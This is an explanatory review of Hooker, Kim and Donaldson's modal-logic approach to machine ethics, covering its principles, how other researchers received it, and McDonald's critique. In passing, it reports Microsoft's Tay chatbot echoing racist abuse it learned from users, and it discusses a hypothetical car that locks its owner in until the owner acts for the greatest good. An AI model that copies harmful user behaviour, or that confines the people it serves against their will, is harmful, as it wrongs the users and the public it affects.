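# Reception and criticism of John Hooker's logic-based machine ethics

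## What did Hooker and Kim propose?

John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim, later joined by Thomas Donaldson, proposed deriving a machine's ethical rules from an analysis of what it means to act for reasons, and writing those rules in the notation of modal logic. Their proposal belongs to machine ethics, the project of building machines that can judge or constrain their own conduct by ethical standards. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, described the goal as machine behavior toward users that is "ethically acceptable". The few published responses to Hooker's version are mostly short citations, with one sustained critique.

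Hooker and Kim work at Carnegie Mellon University's business school, where Kim teaches business ethics. Hooker holds doctorates in philosophy and operations research (the mathematics of planning and decision), according to the university's profile *John Hooker*. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim asked which rules a human programmer may ethically put into a machine. In a magazine article, *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2019), they applied the same reasoning to machines that would act for reasons of their own. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, who is at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, gave the fullest statement of the argument in *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021). They revised the formulas and added a role for machine learning.

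Deontology judges an action by duties and by the reasons for it, not only by its results. Its central figure is Immanuel Kant, whose supreme principle, the categorical imperative, requires people (in one of its versions) to act only on a principle they could will everyone to act on. Modal logic adds operators for what is possible and what is necessary to ordinary logic, and quantified modal logic also has signs for "all" and "some". Hooker and his co-authors reinterpret the operators so that "possible" means, roughly, that an agent could believe something without being irrational.

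### The complaint about intuition

Hooker and Kim begin their 2018 paper by disputing the approach of Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, who had built systems that learn ethical principles from the verdicts of ethicists. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes one of these systems. An ethicist gives the program a dilemma with two possible actions, scores each action with a whole number for every duty at stake (positive if the action satisfies the duty, negative if it violates it), and tells the program which action is preferable. The program then searches for a rule consistent with every verdict so far. The approach draws on the theory of W. D. Ross, who thought that people have several duties, that these sometimes conflict, and that the convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics.

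In one of the Andersons' cases, a patient refuses to take a medication on time. The medication would make the patient a little more comfortable, and skipping it does no harm. The system must decide whether to tell the overseer. In Hooker and Kim's reconstruction, notifying scores 0 for avoiding harm, 1 for benefit and −2 for autonomy, while keeping quiet scores 0, −1 and 2. The Andersons take keeping quiet to be the right answer, on the authority of two biomedical ethicists, and the program learns from that answer.

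Hooker and Kim object that an intuition is not an argument, and that irrelevant features of a situation can sway it. They also doubt that professional ethicists have better intuitions than anyone else. Their evidence for this was thin in 2018. They acknowledged in a footnote that the survey they cited dealt with whether ethicists behave as they believe, and only indirectly with ethicists' intuitions. The 2021 paper cites studies that tested philosophers' judgments directly and found them open to the same distortions as lay people's. The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions in cases where ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may be unable to avoid deciding, since declining to choose is itself a choice.

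In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons trace their method to John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which one generalizes from intuitions about particular cases, tries the generalization on further cases and revises it. It would therefore be unfair to say they just feed gut feelings to a computer. But the further cases are also judged by intuition, so the complaint still applies, though with less force.

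Hooker and Kim also object to the scoring because it makes the value of one person's autonomy depend on how many others would benefit from violating it, and they see no reason why it should. Suppose a company's false testimony sends a manager unjustly accused of fraud to prison, which satisfies the media and raises the share price. If ten thousand people each gain one unit of benefit, the system has to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to forbid the act, but if only one stockholder gains, −2 is enough.

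This example works only against a system that adds its scores together, which GenEth does not do. Its principles set minimum differences for individual duties and join them with "and" and "or". One action can be preferable to another simply because it does better on autonomy by at least some fixed amount, regardless of the other duties. Even the rule that Hooker and Kim quote from the Andersons' medical work takes this form. It calls for challenging a patient's decision if the decision is not fully autonomous and there is either any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to benefit. A similar threshold could protect the manager against ten thousand stockholders or ten million. But that threshold would have to come from ethicists' verdicts about cases like hers, so what remains of the objection is the complaint about intuition.

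### From "is" to "ought"

By 2021 the target had widened from ethicists' intuitions to human behavior in general. The subject was now value alignment, which means making an AI system act in accord with human values or with justified ethical principles. The authors think much of the field conflates these two aims. One can observe what people value, but not whether they are right to value it.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, call this mistake the naturalistic fallacy, a term they trace to the philosopher G. E. Moore in 1903. They give the example of arguing that because few people tell the truth, not telling the truth is ethical. The inference is invalid, whether or not the conclusion is true, because the conclusion contains an ethical claim that the premise does not. Their standard example from AI is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot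 that learned conversation from Twitter users. Microsoft shut it down after some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages and it replied in kind.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) gives a more telling example than Tay, whose output everybody agrees was bad. Two researchers built a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It behaved well because the pedestrians did. The paper suggests that training it among the jostling crowds of New York might produce a "demon wheelchair". Somebody made an ethical judgment in choosing which pedestrians the wheelchair would learn from, and that judgment did not come from the data.

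Kim and colleagues grant that adding a premise such as "machines ought to have our values" makes the argument valid. But they ask what could justify that premise, given how much research shows people cheating a little, favoring their own group and failing to notice misconduct that benefits them. They also concede that learning from people does not necessarily involve the fallacy, so long as independent ethical principles validate what the machine has learned. The is-ought argument therefore shows that learned norms need support from elsewhere, not that they are wrong. Kim and colleagues try to provide that support in the rest of their proposal.

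According to the 2019 preprint, the Andersons may be assuming that experts' intuitions tend to match valid ethical principles. But nobody can check that without first knowing which principles are valid, and anyone who knows that could use the principles without consulting experts. Alternatively, the Andersons may follow Ross fully and hold that experts directly perceive rightness and wrongness as properties outside the natural order. That view avoids the fallacy, but the preprint describes it as mysterious and hard to put into practice when thoughtful experts disagree.

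### Acting for reasons

Hooker and Kim derive ethical principles from the structure of action, because they hold that neither intuition nor observed behavior can supply them. They start from the difference between doing something and merely having something happen in one's body. A hiccup has causes in the stomach, but nobody chooses to hiccup for a reason. Holding one's breath to stop the hiccups also has physical causes, in the brain, but it can be explained by the person's reasons as well, namely that hiccups are annoying and people say this helps. Hooker and Kim reserve the word "action" for behavior that can be explained in both ways. A mosquito that bites someone is not acting in this sense, because only chemistry and biology explain what it does.

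Philosophers call this a dual standpoint theory, and it has roots in Kant. It lets Hooker and Kim accept that physical causes determine all behavior and still assess an agent's reasons ethically. Those reasons need not be good, only coherent enough to explain why the agent did what it did. Hooker and Kim admit that they cannot argue for the theory in full and invite readers to see what follows from accepting it.

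Since an action rests on reasons, a decision to act has a conditional form: if these reasons apply, do this. Hooker and Kim call this conditional an action plan, and it is what they evaluate. Kant called the principle an agent acts on a "maxim". Hooker (2018), in a preprint of *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, avoids the word because it is unidiomatic in English and brings in Kantian ideas he does not need. The conditional form is also practical, since programmers already write instructions for machines as if-then rules.

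Hooker and Kim derive ethics from this theory of action by adding a premise they call the universality of reason: whether a set of reasons justifies an action cannot depend on who has them. Someone who lies because deception is convenient must therefore regard convenience as justifying the same lie for everybody. But if everybody lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, so the liar's policy would defeat the liar's own purpose. On this view, an ethical principle is a condition that an agent's reasons must meet to be coherent.

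### The three principles

The generalization principle comes straight from the universality of reason. An agent must be able to rationally believe that the plan could still be carried out if everyone adopted it. In the 2021 version, a plan to do A for reasons C passes exactly when this is true:

◇aP(∀x(C(x) ⇒x A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

In the formula, C(a) means that the reasons apply to agent a, and A(a) means that a performs the action. The double arrow in C(x) ⇒x A(x) means that agent x regards the reasons as justifying the action; it is not the "if, then" of ordinary logic. The sign ∀x means "for every agent x", and ∧ means "and". P means that what follows is physically possible. ◇a means that a can rationally believe what follows, that is, rationality does not require a to deny it. The whole formula means that a can rationally believe that it is possible for everyone to have this plan while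 a's reasons still apply and a performs the action.

Hooker and Kim's main example is a theft. A shopper sees watches on open display and steals one. The reasons are C1, that the shopper would like to have an item on display, and C2, that the shopper can get away with stealing it. The action A1 is stealing it. The plan is stated in terms of an item rather than a watch because a plan must be as general as the agent's real reasoning. In the formula, C(x) becomes C1(x) ∧ C2(x) and A(x) becomes A1(x), and C(a) and A(a) change in the same way. The thief must be able to rationally believe that everyone could follow this plan while the thief still wants the item, can still get away with taking it, and takes it.

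If everyone with these reasons stole, the shop would bring in security measures, and C2 would stop being true. The thief cannot rationally believe that everyone has the plan and that stealing is still safe, so the formula is false. The theft is therefore unethical because of a conflict within the thief's own reasons, regardless of the shopkeeper's loss.

The utilitarian principle is about welfare. Utilitarians ordinarily judge an act by how much good it does in total. Kim and colleagues recast this as a demand on the agent's beliefs. Anyone who pursues ends must value something for its own sake, such as happiness, and by the universality of reason must then count it as valuable for everyone. So the agent must be able to rationally believe that no other permissible action would produce more total utility. In symbols, leaving out the reasons C(a) because they stay the same throughout:

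◇a∀A′(E(A′) → u(A) ≥ u(A′))

Here A′ stands for any alternative action, u for total net expected utility, and → for "if, then". E means that the alternative is available in the circumstances and passes the other two principles, so an option that fails either of them is left out of the comparison, however much good it would do. Hooker and Kim allow that some rule giving priority to the worst-off might be more rational than a simple sum, but they keep the sum as a close enough approximation for many practical purposes.

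The autonomy principle forbids an agent to adopt a plan that the agent is rationally constrained to believe is inconsistent with another agent's ethical plan, unless the other has given informed consent. Its argument also runs through universality. If my reasons justify overriding you, they would justify you in overriding me, and I would be endorsing the defeat of my own decisions. Everything then depends on when two plans are consistent. For a plan by a to do A for reasons C, and a plan by b to do A′ for reasons C′, the test is:

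◇aP(A(a) ∧ A′(b)) ∨ ¬□aP(C(a) ∧ C′(b))

Here ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and □a means that rationality requires a to believe what follows. So the plans are consistent if a can rationally believe either that both actions could happen together or that the two sets of reasons could never apply together.

That second half lets a rescuer use force. Suppose agent b wants to catch a bus at a stop across the street and plans to cross if no cars are coming. A car comes, b does not notice, and agent a drags b out of its path. b's crossing and a's preventing it are incompatible, so the first half of the test fails. But b's plan is conditional on no cars approaching, and a's is conditional on a car approaching. These conditions cannot both hold, so the second half is satisfied, and a has used force on b without violating b's autonomy. If the road had been clear, the same force would have been a violation.

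Autonomy in this sense protects only action plans, and Hooker and Kim apply this definition to the medication case. The patient would prefer that the overseer not know, but a preference is not an action plan, so telling the overseer does not interfere with any plan. Telling the overseer would violate autonomy only if it led to the loss of a privilege the patient planned to use, and even that would not be a violation if the patient had consented on entering the institution. The conclusion follows from the definition, but Hooker and Kim give no reason to accept that definition to a reader who thinks autonomy includes some control over private information.

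### Who decides what

In 2018 the human programmer supplied all the facts. The 2021 paper leaves much of that work to observation and machine learning, making the proposal a hybrid of explicit principles and learning from data. Applied to a particular plan, each principle yields what the authors call a test proposition, a statement that must be true of the world if the plan is to be ethical. The formula about the watch is an example. To gather evidence on whether it is true, one might ask shop owners how they would react if theft became widespread. The authors insist that such learning "does none of the normative work".

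Popular opinion can still matter a great deal as one fact among others. Suppose a driver wants to pull out into a busy road without waiting for a gap. In some countries other drivers expect this and make room, but elsewhere it causes accidents. Which action has the greater expected utility depends on local expectations, so a survey of them is relevant to the ethical judgment. In other cases surveys are irrelevant. When a pedestrian dashes in front of a car and another car is close behind, the driver must brake, because failing to brake is certain to thwart the pedestrian's plans, while braking only risks a collision. According to the 2019 preprint, physics decides this case. The decisive step in the bus-stop case is a contradiction between two conditions, which logic can establish without data.

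The scheme has a gap at ◇a, which concerns what an agent can *rationally* believe, because a poll measures only what people do believe. Kim and colleagues noticed this in their first sketch of the hybrid and suggested that common opinion might serve as a first approximation of rational belief.

The 2021 paper defines no deductive system (rules for deriving one formula from another) and no formal semantics (an exact account of what makes a formula true). By its own account, it borrows logical notation only to state the principles more rigorously. It does not try to show that deontology is better than its rivals, and it refers readers elsewhere for a full defense of the principles. It presents the three principles as necessary conditions for ethical conduct and does not claim that the list is complete. Its aims are more modest than those of 2018, when Hooker and Kim said that ethical rules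 for machines "can be derived from first principles". The paper leaves engineering aside, except to require that the part of an AI system that makes ethically relevant decisions consist of rules, because only rules can be action plans.

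## Where do other researchers place the proposal, and how much do they use it?

Researchers in machine ethics usually sort systems by how the ethics gets into the machine. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) uses a scheme that Allen, Smit and Wallach proposed in 2005. A top-down designer assumes that people already know enough about right and wrong, and translates that knowledge into a form the machine can follow. This makes the machine predictable, but the translation can lose or distort information because people seldom state what they know about ethics in enough detail for a program. A bottom-up designer has the machine learn how to act from labeled examples, but it may learn the wrong rules or fail on unfamiliar cases. A hybrid system combines the two approaches.

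The 2018 paper is top-down, since its machine learns nothing. Kim and colleagues classed it this way themselves in 2021, when they listed it among "logic-based" works and equated logic-based value alignment with top-down design. They also named Selmer Bringsjord as a predecessor, saying his group was the first they knew of to state philosophically defensible principles in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

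Besides the is-ought argument, Kim and colleagues gave a reason from cognitive science for preferring logic. Someone who can think that it is wrong for Jane to lie to Mary can also think that it is wrong for Mary to lie to Jane. Kim and colleagues took this to show that moral reasoning uses rules, and they cited a 1988 argument by Fodor and Pylyshyn that networks trained purely on associations cannot make such swaps reliably. They declined to settle that debate. Language models now make these swaps easily, but the is-ought argument does not depend on how the debate is settled.

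### What "hybrid" means in the 2021 paper

Kim and colleagues call their 2021 design a hybrid. In the 2005 scheme, the bottom-up part of a hybrid learns ethics, but in their design it supplies only knowledge of the world, and the ethics are top-down.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference with an ambulance whose controller plans to use the siren and lights whenever they would shorten the trip, emergency or not. The plan passes the generalization principle only if the controller can rationally believe that sirens would still speed up the trip if every ambulance did this. If data show that most drivers would ignore overused sirens, the plan fails. Now suppose that crews in some city already use the siren on routine trips. A machine that learned norms by watching them would pick up the habit unless somebody had written a rule against it. Kim and colleagues' design gives the crews' habit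 no weight and relies instead on data about how other drivers would respond.

In 2019 Kim and colleagues described the earlier hybrid by Allen, Smit and Wallach as pedagogy, concerned with how to teach a machine ethics, and their own as epistemology, concerned with what justifies the ethics it is taught. They grant that rewarding a machine for behavior already judged to be right may work well, as it does with children, but they deny that it amounts to ethical reasoning.

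Kim and colleagues changed their position on a closer rival, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, who had suggested in 2017 that explicit ethical rules should constrain what a machine learns from observing people. In their 2019 preprint, Kim and colleagues rejected this, writing that ethical principles "are not constraints on what is learned from observation". In 2021 they wrote that they "follow this very path" and develop their principles as constraints. They still asked what the machine is free to learn within the constraints, and applied the is-ought argument to that. The formulas are nearly the same in both papers, so the change was almost entirely in how they described the design.

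The 2021 proposal counts as a hybrid if a hybrid system needs to learn only information, but not if it must learn norms. In *Computational Machine Ethics*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) warn that labels such as "bottom-up" and "hybrid" are partly a matter of interpretation.

### The surveys

Tolmeijer and colleagues selected 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. Their reference list contains nothing by Hooker, Kim or Donaldson, probably because of their selection rules. A paper had to implement a system, describe one in enough detail for others to implement it, or provide a language for coding ethical cases. They excluded purely theoretical work and general proposals without implementation details. Hooker and Kim had formulas in 2018 but no system, and the 2021 paper came out after the survey.

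The survey does, however, cover one of Hooker and Kim's arguments. Tolmeijer and colleagues discuss the view, which they attribute to the Andersons among others, that a machine should not act autonomously where there is no consensus on the right action. They reply that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension, as Hooker and Kim had argued against the Andersons two years earlier. Tolmeijer and colleagues support this reply with older philosophical work on acts and omissions, and add that keeping such machines idle gives up their benefits, such as the reduction in traffic accidents that autonomous cars could bring.

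The selection rules do not explain the omission from the 2025 survey as easily, because Zhong and colleagues cover conceptual work and formalizations as well as working systems. Their category for Kant's categorical imperative lists four works, by Ganascia, by Berreby and colleagues, by Lindner and Bentzen, and by Singh. Neither Hooker nor Kim appears there or anywhere else in the survey's table of the ethical sources that researchers have drawn on. Zhong and colleagues say they aimed for a representative overview, not an exhaustive one, but they still did not choose Hooker and Kim's work as an example of Kantian machine ethics.

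Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, make much more use of the proposal. They study systems in which people and software agents act together, and use "macro ethics" to mean the ethics of governing such a system as a whole, rather than the choices of a single agent. One of their examples is a smart home that controls when the heating turns on for residents who want different things. They reviewed 60 papers to see which ethical principles computer scientists had used and how.

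They take the idea behind test propositions from the 2021 paper, and they conclude that principles can help people think through dilemmas methodically. They also cite the paper when they define Kantian ethics, which they say begins with the difference between free action and mere behavior. In discussing utilitarianism, they borrow the suggestion that maximizing utility could be one necessary condition among several, which they think might ease the familiar worry that a few people will suffer for the benefit of the many. They cite the paper for their definition of *top-down*, but they cite Berreby and colleagues for their definition of "hybrid", although the 2021 paper's subtitle is "A Hybrid Approach".

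These are real uses, but they don't include the logic. Woodgate and Ajmeri list Kim and colleagues in their tables under conceptual frameworks for Kantian and utilitarian ethics, not under applications. When they explain how a designer might implement Kant's principle, they describe work by Limarga and colleagues and by Berreby and colleagues, but leave out the generalization formula.

Woodgate and Ajmeri cite Kim and colleagues for a notion of autonomy that comes in degrees, which a fair system should bring up to a minimum level for everyone. This differs from the original meaning, because Kim and colleagues treat respect for autonomy as consistency between plans, and nothing in their 2021 formulas measures an amount of autonomy. Woodgate and Ajmeri also recommend weighing principles against one another when they conflict, whereas Kim and colleagues do no weighing and require a plan to pass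 all three tests.

### Machines that explain themselves

Another researcher took up Hooker and Kim's claim, in the conclusion of their 2018 paper, that a machine built on their principles could explain an action by citing the "maximal action plan" behind the rule that prompted it. This is the plan in its most general form. Suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren to get through traffic to an appointment with the boss. If the driver would do the same to pick up children from day care, the boss is not really part of the reason. The maximal plan is to use the siren whenever it is very important to be on time, the driver would otherwise be late, and the driver can get away with it.

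The philosopher Tyler Cook mentions this claim in one sentence of a footnote to a qualified defense of top-down design. The defense formed part of Cook's dissertation, according to Ohio State University's *Congratulations to Tyler Cook on his Ph.D* (2023). Cook credits Hooker and Kim with noticing an advantage that most writers on top-down design had missed, and observes that they say nothing further about it.

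Cook is right that the claim needed more work. Hooker and Kim leave it to humans to identify the maximal plans, so the machine would repeat reasons that a programmer had given it. A user would learn which rule the machine was applying, but not whether the programmer had described the reasons correctly. In the 2021 version, if a learned model supplies the judgment that drivers would ignore overused sirens, citing the plan also fails to explain how the model reached that judgment. Cook raises a similar difficulty about another hybrid, by Song and Yeung, whose machine-learning component leaves some decisions opaque.

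### The technical manual objection

Cook defends top-down design on grounds of predictability and scrutability. Designers who choose a decision procedure and make sure it satisfies their ethical theory know what sort of behavior to expect. Predictability comes in degrees, and a machine whose procedure satisfied the theory only half the time would be much less predictable. Scrutability means that people can follow how the machine reaches its decisions. They may not always be able to, but they are better placed to do so with a procedure they wrote than with one the machine keeps revising.

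This view faces what Cook calls the technical manual objection, which draws on work by the philosopher Julia Annas. A person can operate a computer by following the manual, but it is doubtful that anyone becomes ethically wise that way. For example, a doctor deciding which patient to treat first has to weigh many considerations, and no procedure seems to settle how they combine. Similarly, if only a lie will prevent undeserved suffering, the principles that deception is bad and that undeserved suffering is bad don't settle what the agent should do, though years of experience might help the agent decide.

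Cook replies that the objection applies only to machines meant to make decisions like these. Where the ethical questions have fairly uncontroversial answers, following instructions may be good enough, and designers should prefer top-down methods because they are predictable and open to scrutiny. People would keep the hard decisions for themselves. Cook accepts that many machine ethicists would find this disappointing.

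Hooker and Kim would have particular reason to object to limiting top-down machines to questions whose answers are already agreed. They wanted machine ethics to make progress on dilemmas that human ethicists cannot resolve, and they called the Andersons' system "helpless" where ethicists disagree. Where the answers are agreed, the Andersons' method can work too, because it has the verdicts it needs to learn from. Hooker and Kim also regard precise principles as a first step toward automating ethical reasoning. According to Ohio State University, Cook's dissertation argues that building AI capable of theorizing about ethics would be risky.

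Hooker and Kim have a partial answer to the manual objection. The objection is strongest against an unordered list of principles, and theirs are ordered, since the utilitarian principle compares only options that have passed the other two tests. But somebody still has to decide which reasons belong in the action plan and what an agent can rationally believe about the consequences, and experience could matter a good deal to both decisions. Cook, following Ross, suggests resolving conflicts between principles by weighting them by intuitive judgment. This would not help Hooker and Kim, who developed their method to avoid such judgments.

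Hooker and Kim's method may also make easy cases controversial. The Andersons treated the medication case as one with a known answer. Hooker and Kim deny that notifying the overseer violates autonomy and assume that it produces more utility, so their analysis favors notifying, the opposite of the Andersons' answer. A hospital that wanted a machine for uncontroversial decisions would then have to resolve this disagreement before installing one.

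### The Andersons since the critique

*Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) is an interview in which the Andersons restated their approach three years after Hooker and Kim's paper. Michael Anderson again proposed drawing principles from cases on which people agree. Susan Leigh Anderson said machines should not take on all human values, because people are prone to unethical behavior and "we can do better than model human behavior". She therefore shares Hooker and Kim's distrust of imitating people, though she still thinks agreed cases are a sound place to start.

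The interviewers also asked whether a machine might get stuck calculating between two opposed duties. Michael Anderson answered that if the duties are that closely matched, the machine can choose either one when time runs out. None of these answers mentions Hooker and Kim, but this one bears on their complaint that a machine may be unable to avoid deciding. It lets the machine act when its duties are tied, but it does not help when experts disagree about which duty is stronger, because then the machine has no agreed cases from which to learn the principle.

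## Are the three principles the right ones?

Fritz McDonald, a philosopher at Oakland University, wrote the one sustained critique of the proposal, *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* (2022). McDonald argues that the three principles forbid some innocent acts, permit some wrong ones and are too demanding for everyone. A search found no published reply by Hooker, Kim or Donaldson, so the best answers to McDonald have to come from their own papers.

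### The last slice of brie

McDonald considers two guests at a party who both want the last slice of brie. One reaches the table first and takes it. McDonald thinks this guest has done nothing wrong, but the autonomy principle seems to imply that taking the slice is wrong because it defeats the other guest's plan.

The case fails both halves of the 2021 consistency test. The two actions cannot happen together because there is only one slice, and the two sets of reasons can apply together because both guests can want it. The first guest has therefore violated the other guest's autonomy, unless the other guest consented.

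The principle protects only ethical plans, which makes the case harder. Kim and colleagues count a plan as unethical if it violates one of the other two principles or interferes with a plan that does not, "and so on recursively". Each guest's plan interferes with the other's, so both count as unethical. But interfering with an unethical plan is not a violation, so both then count as ethical, and the result keeps alternating.

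Adding a condition to the guests' plans clears the first guest only if each plans to take the slice on the condition of reaching the plate first, since they cannot both be first. It is not enough that the second guest planned to take the slice only if it was still there. A condition like that clears the rescuer in the bus-stop case, but the slice is still there when the first guest reaches for it, so both sets of reasons apply and the first guest still fails the test. Many guests probably do plan to take the slice only if they get there first, but the condition has to be a real part of their reasons. Otherwise one could rewrite any victim's plans to apply only if nobody interferes, and no interference would ever count as a violation.

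Implied consent handles the brie case better. According to Hooker, an agent implicitly consents to an interference if others are rationally bound to assume that the agent would interfere with the same plan in the same circumstances, and if giving this consent is itself a coherent plan. For example, a householder may tie up a burglar who would do the same if their positions were reversed. Likewise, a guest who was heading for the brie, knowing that somebody else wanted it, implicitly consents to the first guest taking it, having planned to do the same. A politer guest, who planned to take the slice only if nobody else wanted it, is no problem either, because the first guest does want it and so the two guests' reasons contradict each other. Party customs help make it reasonable to attribute one of these attitudes to a stranger. Kim and colleagues mention implied consent in 2021 but leave it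 out of their formula, so the brie case counts against the formula more than against the theory behind it.

### Plans that nobody could will

McDonald also thinks the generalization principle permits too much. Someone might refuse ever to help others because helping is a nuisance. A world where everyone lived like this would be grim but possible, and ignoring people would still save trouble there, so the plan passes. Kant agreed that such a world was possible but argued that nobody could rationally will it, since anyone who has aims will sometimes need other people's help. The philosopher Onora O'Neill calls this a volitional inconsistency. In a conceptual inconsistency, the agent could not carry out the plan if everyone had it. McDonald objects that Kim and colleagues test only for conceptual inconsistency.

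Calling their test "conceptual" is slightly misleading. A world full of watch thieves is easy to conceive, but stealing would no longer be safe there, so the thief's reasons would stop applying. This is close to what *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) calls a practical contradiction, in which an action would no longer achieve its purpose if everyone did it. Such a test rules out some violence that a purely logical test would allow. Murder is conceivable however common it becomes, but killing for money is a poor way to get rich if other people will kill you for the same money. The test still allows refusing to help, because refusing achieves its purpose even when everyone does it.

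Kim and colleagues can instead condemn the refusal under the utilitarian principle, because refusing produces less utility than helping if a small effort would spare somebody great suffering. Hooker defends this principle by arguing that people who do nothing to promote happiness do not really value it, which resembles Kant's question about what one could will. But Kant left people some latitude over when and whom to help, while the utilitarian principle requires whatever does the most good. Using it here therefore strengthens the complaint that the proposal is too demanding.

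McDonald also adopts an objection from the philosopher Thomas Powers that such a test identifies only what is forbidden, not what is required. This matters less than it seems, because the principles also apply to omissions. In their driving example, Kim and colleagues conclude that the driver should brake because the plan not to brake fails the test.

### Agreeing to mistreatment

In Hooker's ethics, autonomy depends on what people plan. McDonald asks whether it would be right to sell someone into slavery if that person had planned to be sold. An unfair contract raises the same problem. The victim has agreed to it, a world with many such contracts is possible, and the utilitarian principle may even require the contract if it maximizes total utility.

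McDonald gives two examples involving self-driving cars. In "Lock", a buyer accepts terms of sale under which the car stays locked unless the driver is doing whatever most benefits the greatest number of people. In "Veer", everybody uses a self-driving car, and the whole society has agreed that when a crash seems inevitable, a car may save its occupants by swerving toward a pedestrian, or toward a group smaller than the number of people inside the car. McDonald argues that both arrangements pass all three tests but are still wrong, because Lock treats the driver's future self merely as a means and Veer treats the pedestrians the same way.

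As a remedy, McDonald proposes giving more weight to the Formula of Humanity, Kant's rule never to treat a person merely as a means. The rule applies to how people treat themselves as well as how they treat others. Someone who gets help by making a false promise breaks the rule, even if the help does more good than the lie does harm.

But the agreements in Lock and Veer probably do not count as informed consent in Hooker and Kim's sense. They wrote in 2018 that staff at an institution must make sure a patient understands the consequences of consenting, perhaps by discussing them, and should not simply hand over "a sheaf of papers to sign". The patient must also have realistic alternatives. A car's terms and conditions are much like the sheaf of papers, and buyers in Lock cannot know which of their future plans the car will block. In Veer, a pedestrian who disagreed with the policy would have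 to stay off the streets, and small children have not agreed to anything. Without valid consent, running over a pedestrian violates the autonomy principle, so the policy is forbidden.

McDonald could change the cases so that everyone understood the terms and had a real choice. Slavery would then be the hardest case. Kim and colleagues list enslavement among the extreme violations of autonomy because it interferes with so many plans, but they do not discuss a person who consents to it. In their 2019 magazine article, Hooker and Kim require that giving consent itself be a coherent action plan. They might argue that people who agree to have all their later decisions overruled are deciding not to do what they decide, which is the contradiction Hooker and Kim find in violating autonomy.

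However, consent to surgery also lets others defeat some of a person's later plans. In Hooker and Kim's example, complications from an operation ruin a patient's trip the following month. They see no violation, because the patient changed the plan to "If there are no complications from surgery, then travel next month" by signing the release. A slave's plans could all carry a similar condition, such as "if my owner permits". Hooker and Kim give no rule for how many plans people can make conditional before their consent stops being coherent.

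The Formula of Humanity would set a limit, because it does not allow people to give up their standing as persons. Kim and colleagues trace their autonomy principle to this formula but keep only part of it. Their test compares one agent's plans with another's, so it cannot represent what people owe themselves.

The formula does not settle Veer as easily as McDonald suggests. The occupants of the swerving car need only the space where the pedestrian is standing. They would survive just as well if the street were empty, so it is not clear that anyone uses the pedestrian as a means. McDonald based the case on John Harris's "survival lottery", but there the victim is plainly a means, because doctors kill a healthy person chosen by lot and use the organs to save several patients.

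Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, proposes using only the Formula of Universal Law, following scholars who hold that all of Kant's formulas give the same results. If these scholars are right, adding the Formula of Humanity to a full version of Kant's test would not change any verdicts. But this does not help Hooker and his co-authors, because their generalization principle leaves out the part of the Formula of Universal Law about what one could will.

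### How much good must an agent do?

McDonald objects that the utilitarian principle leaves no room for acts that are good but optional. Under this principle, anyone who spent an afternoon on private pleasures when they could have been helping others would be acting wrongly. McDonald also doubts that people want machines built on it. Someone who asks a self-driving car to go to the store for brie does not want the car to suggest more beneficial ways to spend the time.

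McDonald's version of the formula leaves out the restriction to alternatives that pass the other two tests. Hooker and Kim stated this restriction in words in 2018, and Kim and colleagues added it to the formula in 2021. With the restriction, the principle never requires sending an innocent manager to prison to please stockholders. But the restriction does little to protect the agent, as opposed to potential victims. Spending the afternoon on charity work violates nobody's autonomy, so it stays in the comparison and probably beats an afternoon of pleasure.

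The phrase "can rationally believe" makes the principle easier to satisfy. A plan fails only if it would be irrational to believe it does as much good as any permissible alternative, and people are often reasonably unsure what would do the most good. But in many cases they know they could do more.

The argument for the principle may also support only a weaker claim. Valuing happiness for its own sake plausibly commits people to doing something to promote it, but not necessarily to producing as much of it as possible. Kim and colleagues attribute this further step to "a utilitarian" without defending it themselves.

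The demanding standard also weakens the protection of autonomy, a point McDonald does not mention. In the 2021 version, a plan that violates the utilitarian principle is unethical, and interfering with an unethical plan does not violate autonomy. A trip to buy brie would therefore lose its protection if it was clearly not the best use of the afternoon. The car in Lock confines its owner only when the owner would otherwise do something less than the best. Under these definitions, the car would not violate the owner's autonomy even if the owner had never agreed to the terms.

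### Certain harm and likely harm

A further problem, not among McDonald's objections, appears in Kim and colleagues' case of a pedestrian who dashes in front of a car while another car follows close behind. They find that braking does not violate the autonomy of the driver behind, because the first driver can rationally believe that it is possible to brake without a collision, "even if this is improbable". Not braking does violate the pedestrian's autonomy. Because this leaves braking as the only option, they see no need to check the other principles.

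The autonomy test depends on whether a harm is avoidable at all, not on how likely it is. Suppose that braking has a 99% chance of killing the driver behind, while not braking is certain to break a pedestrian's leg and ruin a plan to go running. Braking passes because the collision might not happen, and not braking fails because the injury is certain. The utilitarian principle does take probabilities into account, but it applies only to options that pass the other tests, so it can't be used to compare these two. The driver must therefore brake, very probably killing one person to spare another a broken leg.

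When a harmless alternative exists, the utilitarian principle can make up for this weakness. Suppose someone loads five of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, and pulls the trigger while aiming at a stranger. This passes the autonomy test, because the chamber that comes up might be empty. But not pulling the trigger is also permissible and does far more good. The problem arises when every safer option is certain to interfere with somebody's plans.

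The principle of joint autonomy does not solve the problem. Hooker introduces it for cases such as throwing a bomb into a crowd, where the bomber cannot know which people will be hurt. The principle still applies only if the bomber is rationally bound to believe that the bomb will interfere with somebody's plans. One repair would be to ask whether the driver can rationally believe that the other driver *will* be unharmed, rather than merely that the other driver *might* be. This would require deciding how much risk is too much, and the existing formula contains no such threshold.

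### From my reasons to everyone's

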